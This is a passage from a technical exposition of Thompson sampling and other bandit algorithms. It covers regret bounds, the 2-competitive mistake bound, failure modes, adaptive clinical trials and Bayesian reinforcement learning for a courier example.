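The greedy rule pulls the arm with the highest estimated rate, here arm 1. It can settle on a bad arm very early. In an example from Russo and colleagues, three untried arms have true rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two early successes on the worst arm can be enough for the rule to settle on it. But the greedy rule is sometimes optimal. Jacko cites a 1956 proof for two arms whose success rates add up to 1, when the decision maker knows both rates but not which arm has which. If the rates are 0.3 and 0.7, a success on one arm is exactly as informative as a failure on the other, so there is never a reason to pull the worse-looking arm for information.

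Epsilon-greedy adds random dithering. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the decision maker pulls the arm with the highest estimate, and otherwise picks uniformly among all the arms. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, arms 2 and 3 each get about 3.3% of the pulls. Half of the pulls that do not go to arm 1 are therefore wasted on arm 2, which the data had already ruled out, and adding more such arms would increase the waste.

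An upper confidence bound rule gives each arm a bonus for being little tried. In the version that Jacko sets out, the decision maker pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i+\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln(t+1)}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the arm's observed success rate, $n_i$ its number of pulls and $t$ the total number of pulls so far. With $c=2$, as in the original version from 2002, the values are 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so the choice is arm 3. (A success rate of 2.14 is impossible, which shows how generous the bonus is.) If arm 3 kept succeeding 40% of the time, this rule would go on pulling it until it had about 146 pulls. Jacko found in numerical experiments that performance was best at about $c=0.18$, where the same arm would get about 25 pulls. Bayesian versions use a high quantile of the posterior instead. At the 95% quantile arm 3 beats arm 1 by 0.73 to 0.63, but at the 80% quantile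 arm 1 is ahead.

The Gittins index comes from an exact solution to a slightly different problem. A reward $t$ rounds in the future counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. As Berry explains it, an arm's index is the success rate of a fully known arm that would leave us indifferent between the two. In the formula that Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, give, it is

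$$G=\max_{\tau\ge1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t}{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t},$$

where $\tau$ ranges over rules for when to stop pulling the arm. John Gittins and David Jones proved in the 1970s that always pulling the arm with the highest index maximises the expected discounted reward when the arms are independent. The index is also a great saving in computation. If each of $n$ arms can be in $m$ states of knowledge, a direct solution has to deal with $m^n$ combinations, while the indices require only $n$ separate problems of size $m$.

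Whether the index favours arm 1 or arm 3 depends on how heavily future rewards are discounted. *Gittens Index* (2019) reprints values from Gittins's 1979 paper, including 0.5554 for $\alpha=\beta=3$ at $\gamma=0.75$. Arm 3 has one more failure than that, so its index is below 0.5554, while arm 1's is at least 0.6. At $\gamma=0.999$, the index favours arm 3, because even a crude plan that starts with arm 3 beats always pulling arm 1. The plan is to pull arm 3 ten times, keep it for good if at least eight pulls succeed, and otherwise go back to arm 1. The ten pulls are expected to give 1.7 fewer successes than ten pulls of arm 1. The chance of keeping arm 3 is only 9%, but even after weighting by that chance, the expected gain from keeping it is 6.8 successes. The best plan must do at least as well.

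| Rule | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Upper confidence bound, $c=2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gittins index, $\gamma=0.75$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gittins index, $\gamma=0.999$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |

Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves that for normally distributed rewards an arm's Gittins index equals the $\gamma$-quantile of the posterior for its mean, plus an error that vanishes as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. A very patient decision maker who follows the Gittins index therefore acts much like one who uses an upper confidence bound.

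Berry and the mathematician Bert Fristedt showed that no index like the Gittins index is optimal without this kind of discounting, for instance when the aim is to maximise successes over five pulls. Qu and colleagues also cite the economist Michael Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that a decision maker who follows the optimal discounted policy eventually settles on a single arm, and that with positive probability it is the wrong one.

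### Why choose at random?

Thompson sampling is the only rule in the table that turns a considered belief into a lottery over arms 1 and 3. This is puzzling, because a lottery cannot have a higher expected value than the best option in it. If a decision maker chooses action $a$ with probability $\delta(a)$ and the expected value of that action is $V(a)$, then

$$\sum_a\delta(a)\,V(a)\le\max_a V(a).$$

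*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) calls this the Bayesian argument against randomisation. It applies to whole strategies as well as to single choices, so the later benefits of exploration do not rebut it. Some plan that specifies in advance which arm to pull after every possible history is at least as good as any plan that involves chance. Jacko states that, in bandit problems, a random mixture of two choices is optimal only if each of them is optimal by itself.

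The loss from exploring is clearest in the last round. With one pull left, arm 1 has an expected reward of 0.600. Thompson sampling's expected reward is 0.569, because it still pulls arm 3 with probability 0.18, although no later pull can use the result.

The argument assumes that the outcome does not depend on how the decision maker chose the action. In rock-paper-scissors, random play is better than any fixed choice against an opponent who learns your strategy before moving. Clinical trials can also break the assumption, because staff who can predict the next assignment may treat or select patients differently. Berry had wanted some randomness when he adopted Thompson's procedure for cancer trials. Icard adds that randomising provably helps a decision maker with limited memory, even when no other people are involved. For example, somebody who wants to explore in one round out of ten but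 cannot remember the round number can roll a ten-sided die. In 1961 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian decision theory, wrote of the argument that randomisation has no value in statistics, "This conclusion does not sound right; and it is not right" (quoted by Swijtink).

One possible reason for even a website with plenty of memory and no opponent to draw at random is that the best fixed plan exists but may be impossible to find. For two arms and 1,000 rounds, there are about 42 billion combinations of successes and failures to consider, and for three arms about 1.4 quadrillion. Jacko warns against exaggerating the difficulty, because a program on a computer with 31 gigabytes of memory found the optimal first choice for two arms over 4,440 rounds. The argument is therefore weak for a simple two-arm trial, but much stronger when there are more arms or the arms are related.

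This also gives no reason yet to prefer Thompson sampling to an upper confidence bound, which is deterministic and takes as little computation when the arms are separate. Thompson sampling can have a computational advantage in the commuter's problem. Drawn travel times add up along a route, so one draw leaves an ordinary shortest-path problem. The uncertainty about a whole route, measured as a standard deviation, generally does not add up this way, so finding the route with the most optimistic bound can be much harder. Icard's other justification for randomising applies here, which is that it makes sense to choose an option that involves chance if it is the best one you know how to carry out.

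Another reason to mix arms is that choices are sometimes made in batches. Suppose a website has to choose advertisements for its next 1,000 visitors before any results come back. An index rule would give every visitor the same arm, because nothing changes between choices. Independent Thompson draws would send about 820 visitors to arm 1 and 180 to arm 3, much as Thompson proposed for patients. This variety doesn't require randomness, since a planner could assign exactly 180 visitors to arm 3. But random draws let many servers that share a posterior choose independently without coordinating, whereas under an index rule they would all test the same arm at once.

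The reply that comes closest to explaining why the method works is that the random draw roughly approximates the value of information, which is how much the result of a pull is expected to improve later choices. In the three-arm example, someone who knew for certain which of arms 1 and 3 was better would expect 0.617 successes per round, against 0.600 for always pulling arm 1. Over 1,000 rounds, that knowledge would be worth up to about 17 successes. Thompson sampling gives up an expected 0.031 successes in the next round for a chance of gaining some of those 17.

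Qu and colleagues make the connection precise for two arms. They prove that the expected reward $x$ of Thompson sampling's next choice is the value that minimises

$$\big(\mathbb{E}\max(\theta_1,\theta_2)-x\big)^2+\nu x,\qquad \nu=\operatorname{Cov}\big(\theta_1-\theta_2,\ \operatorname{sign}(\theta_1-\theta_2)\big).$$

The squared term favours a high immediate reward, while the other term penalises it and so pushes some pulls towards the arm that looks worse. The weight $\nu$ measures how uncertain the decision maker is about which arm is better and by how much. As that uncertainty disappears, $\nu$ goes to zero and the choice becomes greedy.

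The value of resolving uncertainty about the best arm depends heavily on how many rounds are left to use the knowledge, but the 0.18 for arm 3 stays the same whether one round remains or a million. Qu and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with a policy that minimises the sum of squared expected regrets over all future rounds, which they computed by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last choice. In 20,000 simulated runs with normally distributed rewards, where one arm's mean was known and the other's was not, that policy had substantially lower regret. They then applied one step of the same optimisation to Thompson sampling, choosing each action as if Thompson sampling would make all later choices, and this closed a large part of the gap.

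## How well Thompson sampling performs, and where it fails

Regret depends on the arms' true success rates, so any statement about how well Thompson sampling performs has to specify which rates it covers. One standard fixes the rates and asks for the expected regret in that world. The prior is then only part of the decision maker's procedure, and nobody assumes that it is right. The other standard, Bayesian regret, averages over worlds drawn from the prior. If $R_T(\mu)$ is the expected regret after $T$ rounds when the true rates are $\mu$, the Bayesian regret is

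$$\int R_T(\mu)\,p(\mu)\,d\mu.$$

A limit on regret that holds in every world also holds on average, but regret in some worlds can exceed a limit that holds only on average. If the average regret is 50 and the prior gives one world a probability of 1%, the regret in that world could be as high as 5,000.

### Regret in a fixed world

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how low regret can be in a fixed world. Always pulling arm 1 produces no regret in worlds where arm 1 is best, so the limit covers only consistent strategies, whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ in every world. For arms that pay 1 or 0, the number of pulls $N_i(T)$ of each inferior arm must satisfy

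$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]}{\ln T}\ge\frac{1}{K(\mu_i,\mu^*)},\qquad K(p,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $K(p,q)$ measures how quickly results from an arm with rate $p$ rule out the rate $q$. For arms with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.081. The leading term is then about 85 pulls of the worse arm in 1,000 rounds, for a regret of about 17. In a million rounds, it is about 170 pulls, for a regret of about 34.

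*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves the bound by a change of measure, which means calculating how probable the same results would be in a different world. Suppose a strategy pulls the 0.4 arm only $c\ln T$ times, with $cK<1$. In another world, that arm's rate is slightly above 0.6, so it is the best arm. Results typical of a 0.4 arm are unusual there, but they still occur with a probability of about $e^{-cK\ln T}=T^{-cK}$. When they do, the strategy rarely pulls the best arm, and its regret is proportional to $T$. Its expected regret in the second world is therefore at least of order $T^{1-cK}$, which is a positive power of $T$, so the strategy is not consistent.

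Whether Thompson sampling reaches this limit was an open question until Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that it does for yes-or-no rewards and uniform priors. For every $\varepsilon>0$,

$$R_T\le(1+\varepsilon)\sum_{i:\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{(\mu^*-\mu_i)(\ln T+\ln\ln T)}{K(\mu_i,\mu^*)}+C,$$

where $C$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and the true rates but not on $T$. The usual proof for an upper confidence bound rule separates two causes of a bad pull: the best arm's index falls below its true mean, or a worse arm's index is too high. The first of these is rare for an upper confidence bound. A posterior draw, however, falls below the true mean about half the time, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare the draw with a point somewhat below the mean instead.

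They then have to show that the best arm keeps getting pulled. If it didn't, there would be a long run of rounds in which only worse arms were pulled. Early in that run, the posteriors of those arms would narrow around their true, lower rates. The best arm's draw would then have a fair chance of winning each later round, so it would be extremely unlikely to lose many rounds in a row.

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, reached the same logarithmic rate by another route. For comparison, they quote a guarantee for the original upper confidence bound rule with a leading term of $8\ln T/\Delta$ for each worse arm, where $\Delta$ is that arm's shortfall. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and 1,000 rounds, this comes to 276, which is more than the 200 that a decision maker would lose by pulling the worse arm every time. (The rule itself does better than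 its guarantee.)

Logarithmic bounds of this kind become useless when two arms are nearly equal, because they grow without limit as the gap $\Delta$ shrinks. But confusing nearly equal arms adds little regret, since the total can never exceed $\Delta T$. For two arms, $(\ln T)/\Delta$ and $\Delta T$ are equal when $\Delta=\sqrt{(\ln T)/T}$, which is about 0.03 for 10,000 rounds. A gap of roughly this size is the hardest case because it is too small to detect quickly but large enough to matter. Agrawal and Goyal proved that with $K$ arms Thompson sampling's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, whatever the true rates. No strategy can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{KT}$, so this bound is within a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of the best possible.

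The central step in Agrawal and Goyal's proof compares pulls of a worse arm with pulls of the best one. Choose a threshold between the two true rates, and let $p$ be the probability that the best arm's draw exceeds it. In any round where the worse arm's observed rate and its draw are both close to its true rate,

$$P(\text{pull the worse arm})\le\frac{1-p}{p}\,P(\text{pull the best arm}).$$

When $p=0.9$, for example, the worse arm is at most one ninth as likely to win the round as the best arm. Each pull of the best arm narrows its posterior and tends to bring $p$ closer to 1. The expected value of the ratio shrinks exponentially with the number of those pulls, so the sum of these values stays bounded however long the decision maker continues.

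### Regret averaged over the prior

None of these results gives any credit for a good prior. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, obtained a bound that does. They measure the initial uncertainty about which action $A^*$ is best by its entropy, $H(A^*)=-\sum_a P(A^*=a)\ln P(A^*=a)$. Let $I_t$ be the amount by which the result of round $t$ is expected to reduce this entropy, and let $r_t$ be the expected regret of that round. The information ratio is

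$$\Gamma_t=\frac{r_t^2}{I_t}.$$

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the cost per bit of information about the best action. If it never exceeds $\bar\Gamma$, a short calculation bounds the total regret:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\le\sqrt{\bar\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{I_t}\le\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,T\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T I_t}\le\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,H(A^*)\,T}.$$

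The second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The third holds because nobody can remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with.

The rest of the proof bounds the ratio, using the fact that Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is best. Its regret can be large only if learning that an arm is best would greatly raise the reward we expect from it. In that case, we also learn a lot from the arm's results about whether it is best. Russo and Van Roy show that with $K$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most $K/2$.

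For ten arms that are equally likely to be best, the resulting bound on regret over 1,000 rounds is 107. If the prior gives one arm a 91% chance of being best and the others 1% each, the bound falls to 50. Known relationships between the arms can lower it even more. If a website has 1,000 advertisements, all equally likely to be best, and treats them as unrelated, the bound for 1,000 rounds is 1,858, which exceeds the largest possible regret. If each advertisement's mean reward is a weighted sum of five known features with unknown weights, Russo and Van Roy can replace $K/2$ with $5/2$, and the bound falls to 131.

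A vague prior over such weights has a price, which Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, separated from the cost of long-run learning. They consider $d$ weights with a normal prior, normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and actions whose feature vectors have length at most $r$. Apart from constants and logarithms, they prove that Bayesian regret is at most

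$$\sigma d\sqrt T+dr\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j v_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the prior variance of weight $j$. In earlier bounds the vagueness of the prior multiplied $\sqrt T$. With five weights, a prior standard deviation of 10 for each, $\sigma=r=1$ and 10,000 rounds, the new expression is about 610 and the one it improves on is about 11,200. Zhu and colleagues also give a lower bound, which indicates that no method can avoid the second term. A vague prior therefore costs a fixed amount at the start and does not make every later round more expensive.

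### At most twice as many mistakes

All of these results compare the decision maker with someone who already knows the best arm. A fairer comparison is with the best strategy that starts from the same prior and has to learn in the same way. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that Thompson sampling's expected number of mistakes is at most twice that of any other strategy, for any number of rounds. A mistake is a round in which the decision maker doesn't pull the best arm. The proof requires that the arms are independent under the prior and that an arm changes only when someone pulls it. Sudipto Guha and Kamesh Munagala conjectured the result in 2014 and proved it for two arms. Sellke and Valiant credit the general proof to an early version of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model.

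A single round already shows where the 2 comes from. Let $q_i$ be the posterior probability that arm $i$ is best, and let arm $a$ have the largest. Pulling arm $a$ is a mistake with probability $1-q_a$. Thompson sampling picks arm $i$ with probability $q_i$ and is then right with probability $q_i$, so its chance of a mistake is

$$1-\sum_i q_i^2\le1-q_a^2=(1+q_a)(1-q_a)\le2(1-q_a).$$

For the three arms with probabilities 0.82, 0 and 0.18, the two figures are 0.18 and 0.295. For two arms with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, they are 0.01 and 0.0198, a ratio of 1.98. The ratio approaches 2 as the leading arm's probability approaches 1, so no factor smaller than 2 would be correct.

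With more rounds to come, a pull also affects later choices. Let $L_{n+1}$ be the smallest expected number of mistakes that any strategy can achieve over $n+1$ rounds. Let $H_i$ be the smallest number over $n$ rounds for someone who first gets a free look at the next result from arm $i$. The proof rests on a one-step inequality:

$$L_{n+1}\ge\tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_i q_i^2\Big)+\sum_i q_iH_i.$$

Doubling both sides turns the first term on the right into Thompson sampling's chance of a mistake in the first round. The second term becomes twice the best achievable number of mistakes in the remaining $n$ rounds, averaged over the arms that Thompson sampling might pull first. Therefore, if the factor of 2 holds for $n$ rounds, it also holds for $n+1$. It holds trivially for zero rounds, so it holds for any number of rounds.

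To prove the inequality, Sellke and Valiant compare free looks at different arms. Suppose the best strategy starts by pulling arm $a$ and then follows a plan for $n$ rounds. Someone who got a free look at arm $i$ instead can imitate this by setting that result aside, spending their first round on arm $a$, and then following the plan. When the plan first calls for arm $i$, they use the saved result instead of pulling the arm. If the plan never calls for arm $i$, they run out of rounds just before its last pull. Either way, they pull arm $a$ one extra time and skip one pull of another arm. (When $i$ and $a$ are the same arm, nothing changes.) They lose little if the skipped pull would often have been a mistake.

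Let $X$ be the true state of all the arms, let $Y$ be an independent draw from the posterior, and let arm $i$ be the best arm in $Y$. The claim is that the omitted pull is a mistake at least half as often as $X$ and $Y$ have different best arms.

By symmetry, when the best arms differ, the one in $Y$ has the higher score half the time. If the omitted pull was correct in a case from this half, the plan can't have used the best arm in $Y$, since the omitted pull would then have been of that arm, which is not the best one in $X$. If we now swap between $X$ and $Y$ every arm that the plan never used, the plan gets the same results as before, and because the arms are independent, the new pair is just as probable as the old one. But the high-scoring arm from $Y$ is now the best arm in $X$, and the plan never used it. The omitted pull is always of an arm that was used, so now it is a mistake. The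 new pair also lies outside the half we started with, because the higher score is now in $X$. Swapping the same arms again restores the original pair, so each case without a mistake in this half has its own equally probable case with a mistake outside it, which proves the claim.

The theorem also covers discounted rounds. It counts a pull of the second-best arm as a full mistake even if the two arms are almost equal, so it doesn't limit lost reward to twice the minimum.

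### What the random draw optimises

With two arms, the policy that minimises the sum of squared expected regrets solves the same minimisation as Thompson sampling, but with a different weight on the penalty for immediate reward. Qu and colleagues call this policy Bellman-optimal, after Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming. In place of $\nu$, which measures uncertainty about the better arm, its weight is

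$$\nu^*=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{V_1-V_2}{m_1-m_2}\Big),$$

where $m_i$ is the posterior mean of arm $i$ and $V_i$ is the future squared regret to expect after pulling it. This weight is positive only when one arm pays more now and the other leaves the decision maker better off later. Qu and colleagues call this tension, as opposed to uncertainty.

In one of their examples, arm 1's mean reward has a normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 10, and arm 2's has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.1. Arm 1 is better on average and there is far more to learn about it, so there is no reason to pull arm 2. Thompson sampling still pulls arm 2 with probability 0.42, because arm 1's posterior is so wide that a draw from it often falls below the draw for arm 2.

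Thompson sampling can also explore too little. Suppose one arm has a known mean reward of 0 and the other has a posterior mean of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. Thompson sampling tries the unknown arm with probability 0.42. The Bellman-optimal policy tries it with probability 1, as it does whenever the mean is no more than 0.276 standard deviations below zero. If the mean is −1 instead, Thompson sampling explores more than the Bellman-optimal policy, trying the unknown arm with probability 0.16 rather than 0.08.

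In simulations with two yes-or-no arms and uniform priors, the Bellman-optimal policy had 30% lower regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. Applying one step of the same optimisation to Thompson sampling closed about 90% of that gap. Information-directed sampling, which chooses probabilities each round to minimise Russo and Van Roy's information ratio, did almost as well as the Bellman-optimal policy. Multiplying $\nu$ by a constant does not solve the problem. Qu and colleagues prove that for every constant except 1, there is some prior under which the decision maker commits permanently to one arm even though the other may be better.

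"Optimal" here refers to squared regret. The square of ordinary regret over $T$ rounds is at most $T$ times the sum of squared regrets, so minimising that sum minimises an upper bound on ordinary regret, but not necessarily ordinary regret. The simulations are better evidence that the policy does well on ordinary regret, but they cover only short runs with two arms.

### Four ways to lose

**Thompson sampling explores too much when there are too many arms for the time available.** Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who plays a slot machine with many arms while waiting for friends. If the friends will probably arrive before the gambler could try every arm, looking for the best one is a waste. With 1,000 arms, uniform priors and 20 pulls, Thompson sampling has only about a 0.002 probability of returning to an arm after its first success, because the highest of the 999 uniform draws for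 the other arms is almost always close to 1. It therefore tries a new arm nearly every time and averages about 10 successes. Staying with each arm until it fails and then moving to a new one averages 14. This does not contradict the theorem about mistakes, since both strategies almost certainly miss the best arm in nearly every round. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* proposes a variant that looks for an arm that is good enough instead of the best one.

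**Informative actions that are never optimal.** Suppose exactly one of 100 actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. A further action always gives less than 1, but the amount reveals which of the 100 is best. Russo and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling never takes this action, because it cannot be the best. It tries the others one at a time and fails 49.5 times on average, whereas taking the revealing action first leads to only one mistake. The factor of 2 does not hold here because the revealing action's reward carries information about the other actions, so the actions are not independent.

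Thompson sampling can adapt slowly when an arm's success rate changes. Suppose one arm has paid off 600 times in 1,000 pulls and another 400 times in 1,000, and the first arm's true rate suddenly falls to 0.3. It takes about 2,000 more pulls of the first arm before its posterior mean falls to 0.4, the second arm's observed rate. Those pulls yield about 200 fewer successes than the second arm would have at that rate. Forgetting old results makes the posterior adapt faster, but it also keeps the uncertainty high, so exploration never stops. If the best arm changes every few rounds, what the decision maker learns is out of date before it is useful, and Russo and colleagues suggest exploring less in that case.

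**Rare but very large regret.** Average regret can grow logarithmically even if a few runs go very badly. Suppose one arm is known to succeed 40% of the time, and the other succeeds 60% of the time but starts with a uniform prior. If the better arm fails on its first five pulls, which has a 1% chance of happening, its posterior is Beta(1,6). A draw from that posterior exceeds 0.4 with probability $0.6^6\approx0.047$, so Thompson sampling takes about 21 rounds on average to pull the arm again. After ten straight failures, which have a one-in-10,000 chance, the average wait is 276 rounds.

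Fan and Glynn prove that this is the typical way for things to go wrong: the best arm pays badly at the start and then rarely gets another chance. For strategies that reach the Lai–Robbins limit, including Thompson sampling, they show that

$$P(\text{regret}>x)\approx\frac1x$$

for large $x$ up to a fraction of $T$, where the two sides agree on a logarithmic scale. The result needs a technical condition, which essentially all continuous reward distributions meet. (In the yes-or-no example large losses are rarer, because a pull can't be worse than a failure.) The variability of regret then grows roughly like $\sqrt T$ or faster, although its average grows only like $\ln T$.

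The proof of the Lai–Robbins bound shows why a strategy with a low average loss can still occasionally lose heavily. If a strategy pulls losing arms as seldom as the bound permits, there is a chance of about $1/T$ that misleading results will cause it a loss proportional to $T$, the number of rounds. Fan and Glynn show that, for upper confidence bound rules, exploring $1+b$ times as much reduces the probability of losing more than $x$ from about $1/x$ to about $1/x^{1+b}$. The extra exploration raises the average loss, so a website that runs thousands of small tests may prefer to do without it, but someone who makes one long series of choices has good reason to accept it.

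### Clinical trials

In a clinical trial, a mistake in Sellke and Valiant's sense means giving a patient the inferior treatment. If the priors are right and each result arrives before the next patient does, the expected number of mistakes under Thompson sampling is at most twice that of the best possible design.

Most trials instead assign patients to two treatments in equal numbers throughout. Suppose 30% of patients recover on one treatment and 50% on the other, and 200 patients enrol. Equal assignment gives 100 of them the worse treatment, while an 80 to 20 split in favour of the better one gives it to 40, so 12 more patients recover on average. The case for unequal assignment is strongest for rare diseases, where the people in the trial may be a large share of everyone who will ever need the treatment.

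A trial also has to convince doctors who were not part of it, and unequal groups make this harder. A trial's statistical power is its probability of detecting a real difference. With the usual 5% significance test, equal groups have a power of about 84% in this example, and the split of 160 to 40 has about 68%. Reaching 84% at the same ratio would take about 296 patients. Only 59 of them would get the worse treatment, compared with 100 in the equal split, but the larger trial would take longer, and patients elsewhere would wait longer for the result.

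Early results can also favor the worse treatment. After ten patients on each treatment, there is about a 12% chance that the worse one has had more recoveries. Thompson's rule would then give it to more than half of the next patients, even though the design is meant to give more patients the better treatment.

Patients who enrol late often differ from those who enrol early, and adaptive assignment can turn that difference into a false result. Suppose two treatments are equally good. Among the first 100 patients, 50 get each treatment and 30% recover on either one. The next 100 are less ill, and 50% recover on either treatment, but a small early lead has shifted the assignment to 80 for treatment A and 20 for treatment B. Overall, about 42% recover on A and 36% on B. This is the same error as comparing everyone who took a drug with everyone who did not when the two groups had different blood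 pressure. Comparing patients only with others from the same period removes the error but makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

An adaptive trial can favor the better treatment without producing enough evidence to convince doctors. A University of Michigan trial published in 1985 tested ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on newborns. Each success on a treatment made that treatment more likely for the next infant, and each failure made it less likely. The first infant got ECMO and lived, the second got conventional care and died, and the next ten all got ECMO and lived. The method spared infants in the trial the worse treatment, but with only one infant in the comparison group, the question remained open for many doctors. A later British trial with equal assignment settled it. In that trial, 30 of 93 infants died with ECMO, compared with 54 of 92 without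 it.

Most replies to these objections suggest moderating the method. A trial can assign the first patients equally, set a minimum share for each treatment, or use a gentler function of the probability, as Thompson himself allowed. For example, taking square roots of the probabilities before dividing up the patients turns a split of 76 to 24 into 64 to 36. The method is also more useful when several new treatments share one control group. The trial can keep the control group's share fixed, which protects the comparison, and move patients from the weaker new treatments to the stronger ones. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, and REMAP-CAP, a trial in severe pneumonia, have both used adaptive assignment among several treatments.

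The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs accepts adaptive assignment. According to the guidance, the method does not by itself generally raise the rate of false positives if the analysis accounts for the design, and it works best when outcomes are known soon after treatment. If recovery takes a year to judge and all patients enrol within that year, no results arrive in time to guide assignment.

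## Posteriors over state-action rewards and whole environments

In a Markov decision process, an action with a high reward can still be a poor choice if it leads to a bad state. For example, a bicycle courier might start each delivery either fresh or tired, and be able to ride fast or slowly when fresh but only slowly when tired. A delivery earns 1 if it arrives on time and 0 if it is late. Riding fast makes the delivery more likely to be on time, but it also makes the courier more likely to get tired. The courier doesn't know the on-time rates or the chances of getting tired. Reinforcement learning is learning to act by trial and error in such a setting.

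### Counting rewards and transitions

With few states and actions, a table can hold the whole posterior. Each state-action pair gets a distribution for its mean reward, a Beta for yes-or-no rewards or a normal for quantities. It also gets a Dirichlet distribution for the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_S$ of moving to each of the $S$ states. The Dirichlet extends the Beta to more than two outcomes:

$$p(p_1,\dots,p_S)\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{S}p_i^{\alpha_i-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[p_i]=\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_S}.$$

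A move to state $i$ adds one to $\alpha_i$ and leaves the other counts unchanged. For example, with three possible next states and a uniform prior, one move to the first state changes Dirichlet(1,1,1) to Dirichlet(2,1,1), and the expected probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Suppose the courier starts from uniform priors and makes 24 deliveries:

| State and action | On time | Reward posterior | Fresh / tired afterwards | Transition posterior |
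|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, fast | 8 of 10 | Beta(9,3) | 4 / 6 | Dirichlet(5,7) |
| Fresh, slow | 6 of 10 | Beta(7,5) | 9 / 1 | Dirichlet(10,2) |
| Tired, slow | 0 of 4 | Beta(1,5) | 1 / 3 | Dirichlet(2,4) |

The courier is fresh and has two deliveries left. On the last one only the reward matters, so a fresh courier should ride fast, with an expected reward of 0.75 against 0.58. For the delivery before it, the Bellman equation adds the expected value of the next state to the reward:

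$$Q_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s',a').$$

Here $h$ is the step number and $Q_h$ is the state-action value when the decision maker acts optimally afterwards. With the posterior means, riding fast first is worth $0.75+\frac5{12}(0.75)+\frac7{12}\cdot\frac16\approx1.16$ and riding slowly first about 1.24. The courier should therefore start slowly, even though this makes the first delivery more likely to be late.

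Suppose the courier rides fast anyway, arrives on time and is tired afterwards. The two posteriors for fast riding become Beta(10,3) and Dirichlet(5,8). The advantage of starting slowly grows from 0.076 to 0.084, even though the estimated on-time rate for fast riding rises from 0.75 to 0.77. With a posterior over rewards alone, the same delivery would count as evidence for starting fast.

### Uncertainty passes backwards

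The Bellman equation also carries uncertainty from later states to earlier ones. Let $r_f$ be the on-time rate when riding fast, $r_t$ the rate when tired, and $p$ the chance of staying fresh after a fast ride. If the courier starts fast and rides fast again whenever possible, the two deliveries are worth $(1+p)r_f+(1-p)r_t$. The three unknowns are independent in the posterior, so the variance of this value is

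$$\mathbb{E}[(1+p)^2]\operatorname{Var}(r_f)+\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^2]\operatorname{Var}(r_t)+\operatorname{Var}(p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r_f]-\mathbb{E}[r_t]\big)^2.$$

The terms are 0.029, 0.007 and 0.006, which gives a standard deviation of 0.21 for the value of starting fast. The on-time rate for fast riding has a standard deviation of only 0.12. For starting slowly, the standard deviation is 0.18 for the value and 0.14 for the on-time rate. Fast riding therefore has the more uncertain value even though its reward is more certain, and a courier who looked only at rewards would wrongly judge slow riding to be the more uncertain action.

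The last term, which reflects uncertainty about transitions, would be zero if being fresh and being tired were worth the same. The courier could then ignore how tiring each speed is. The first term is large because the same unknown rate $r_f$ affects both deliveries. If ten deliveries all depended on $r_f$, it would contribute ten times as much to the standard deviation of the total as it would for one delivery. Ten independent, equally uncertain rates would together contribute only about three times as much.

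### Beliefs about values instead of environments

Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, distinguish model-based methods, which estimate rewards and transitions and then plan, from model-free methods, which learn values or policies directly. The standard model-free example is Q-learning. After action $a$ in state $s$ earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it updates

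$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\hat Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

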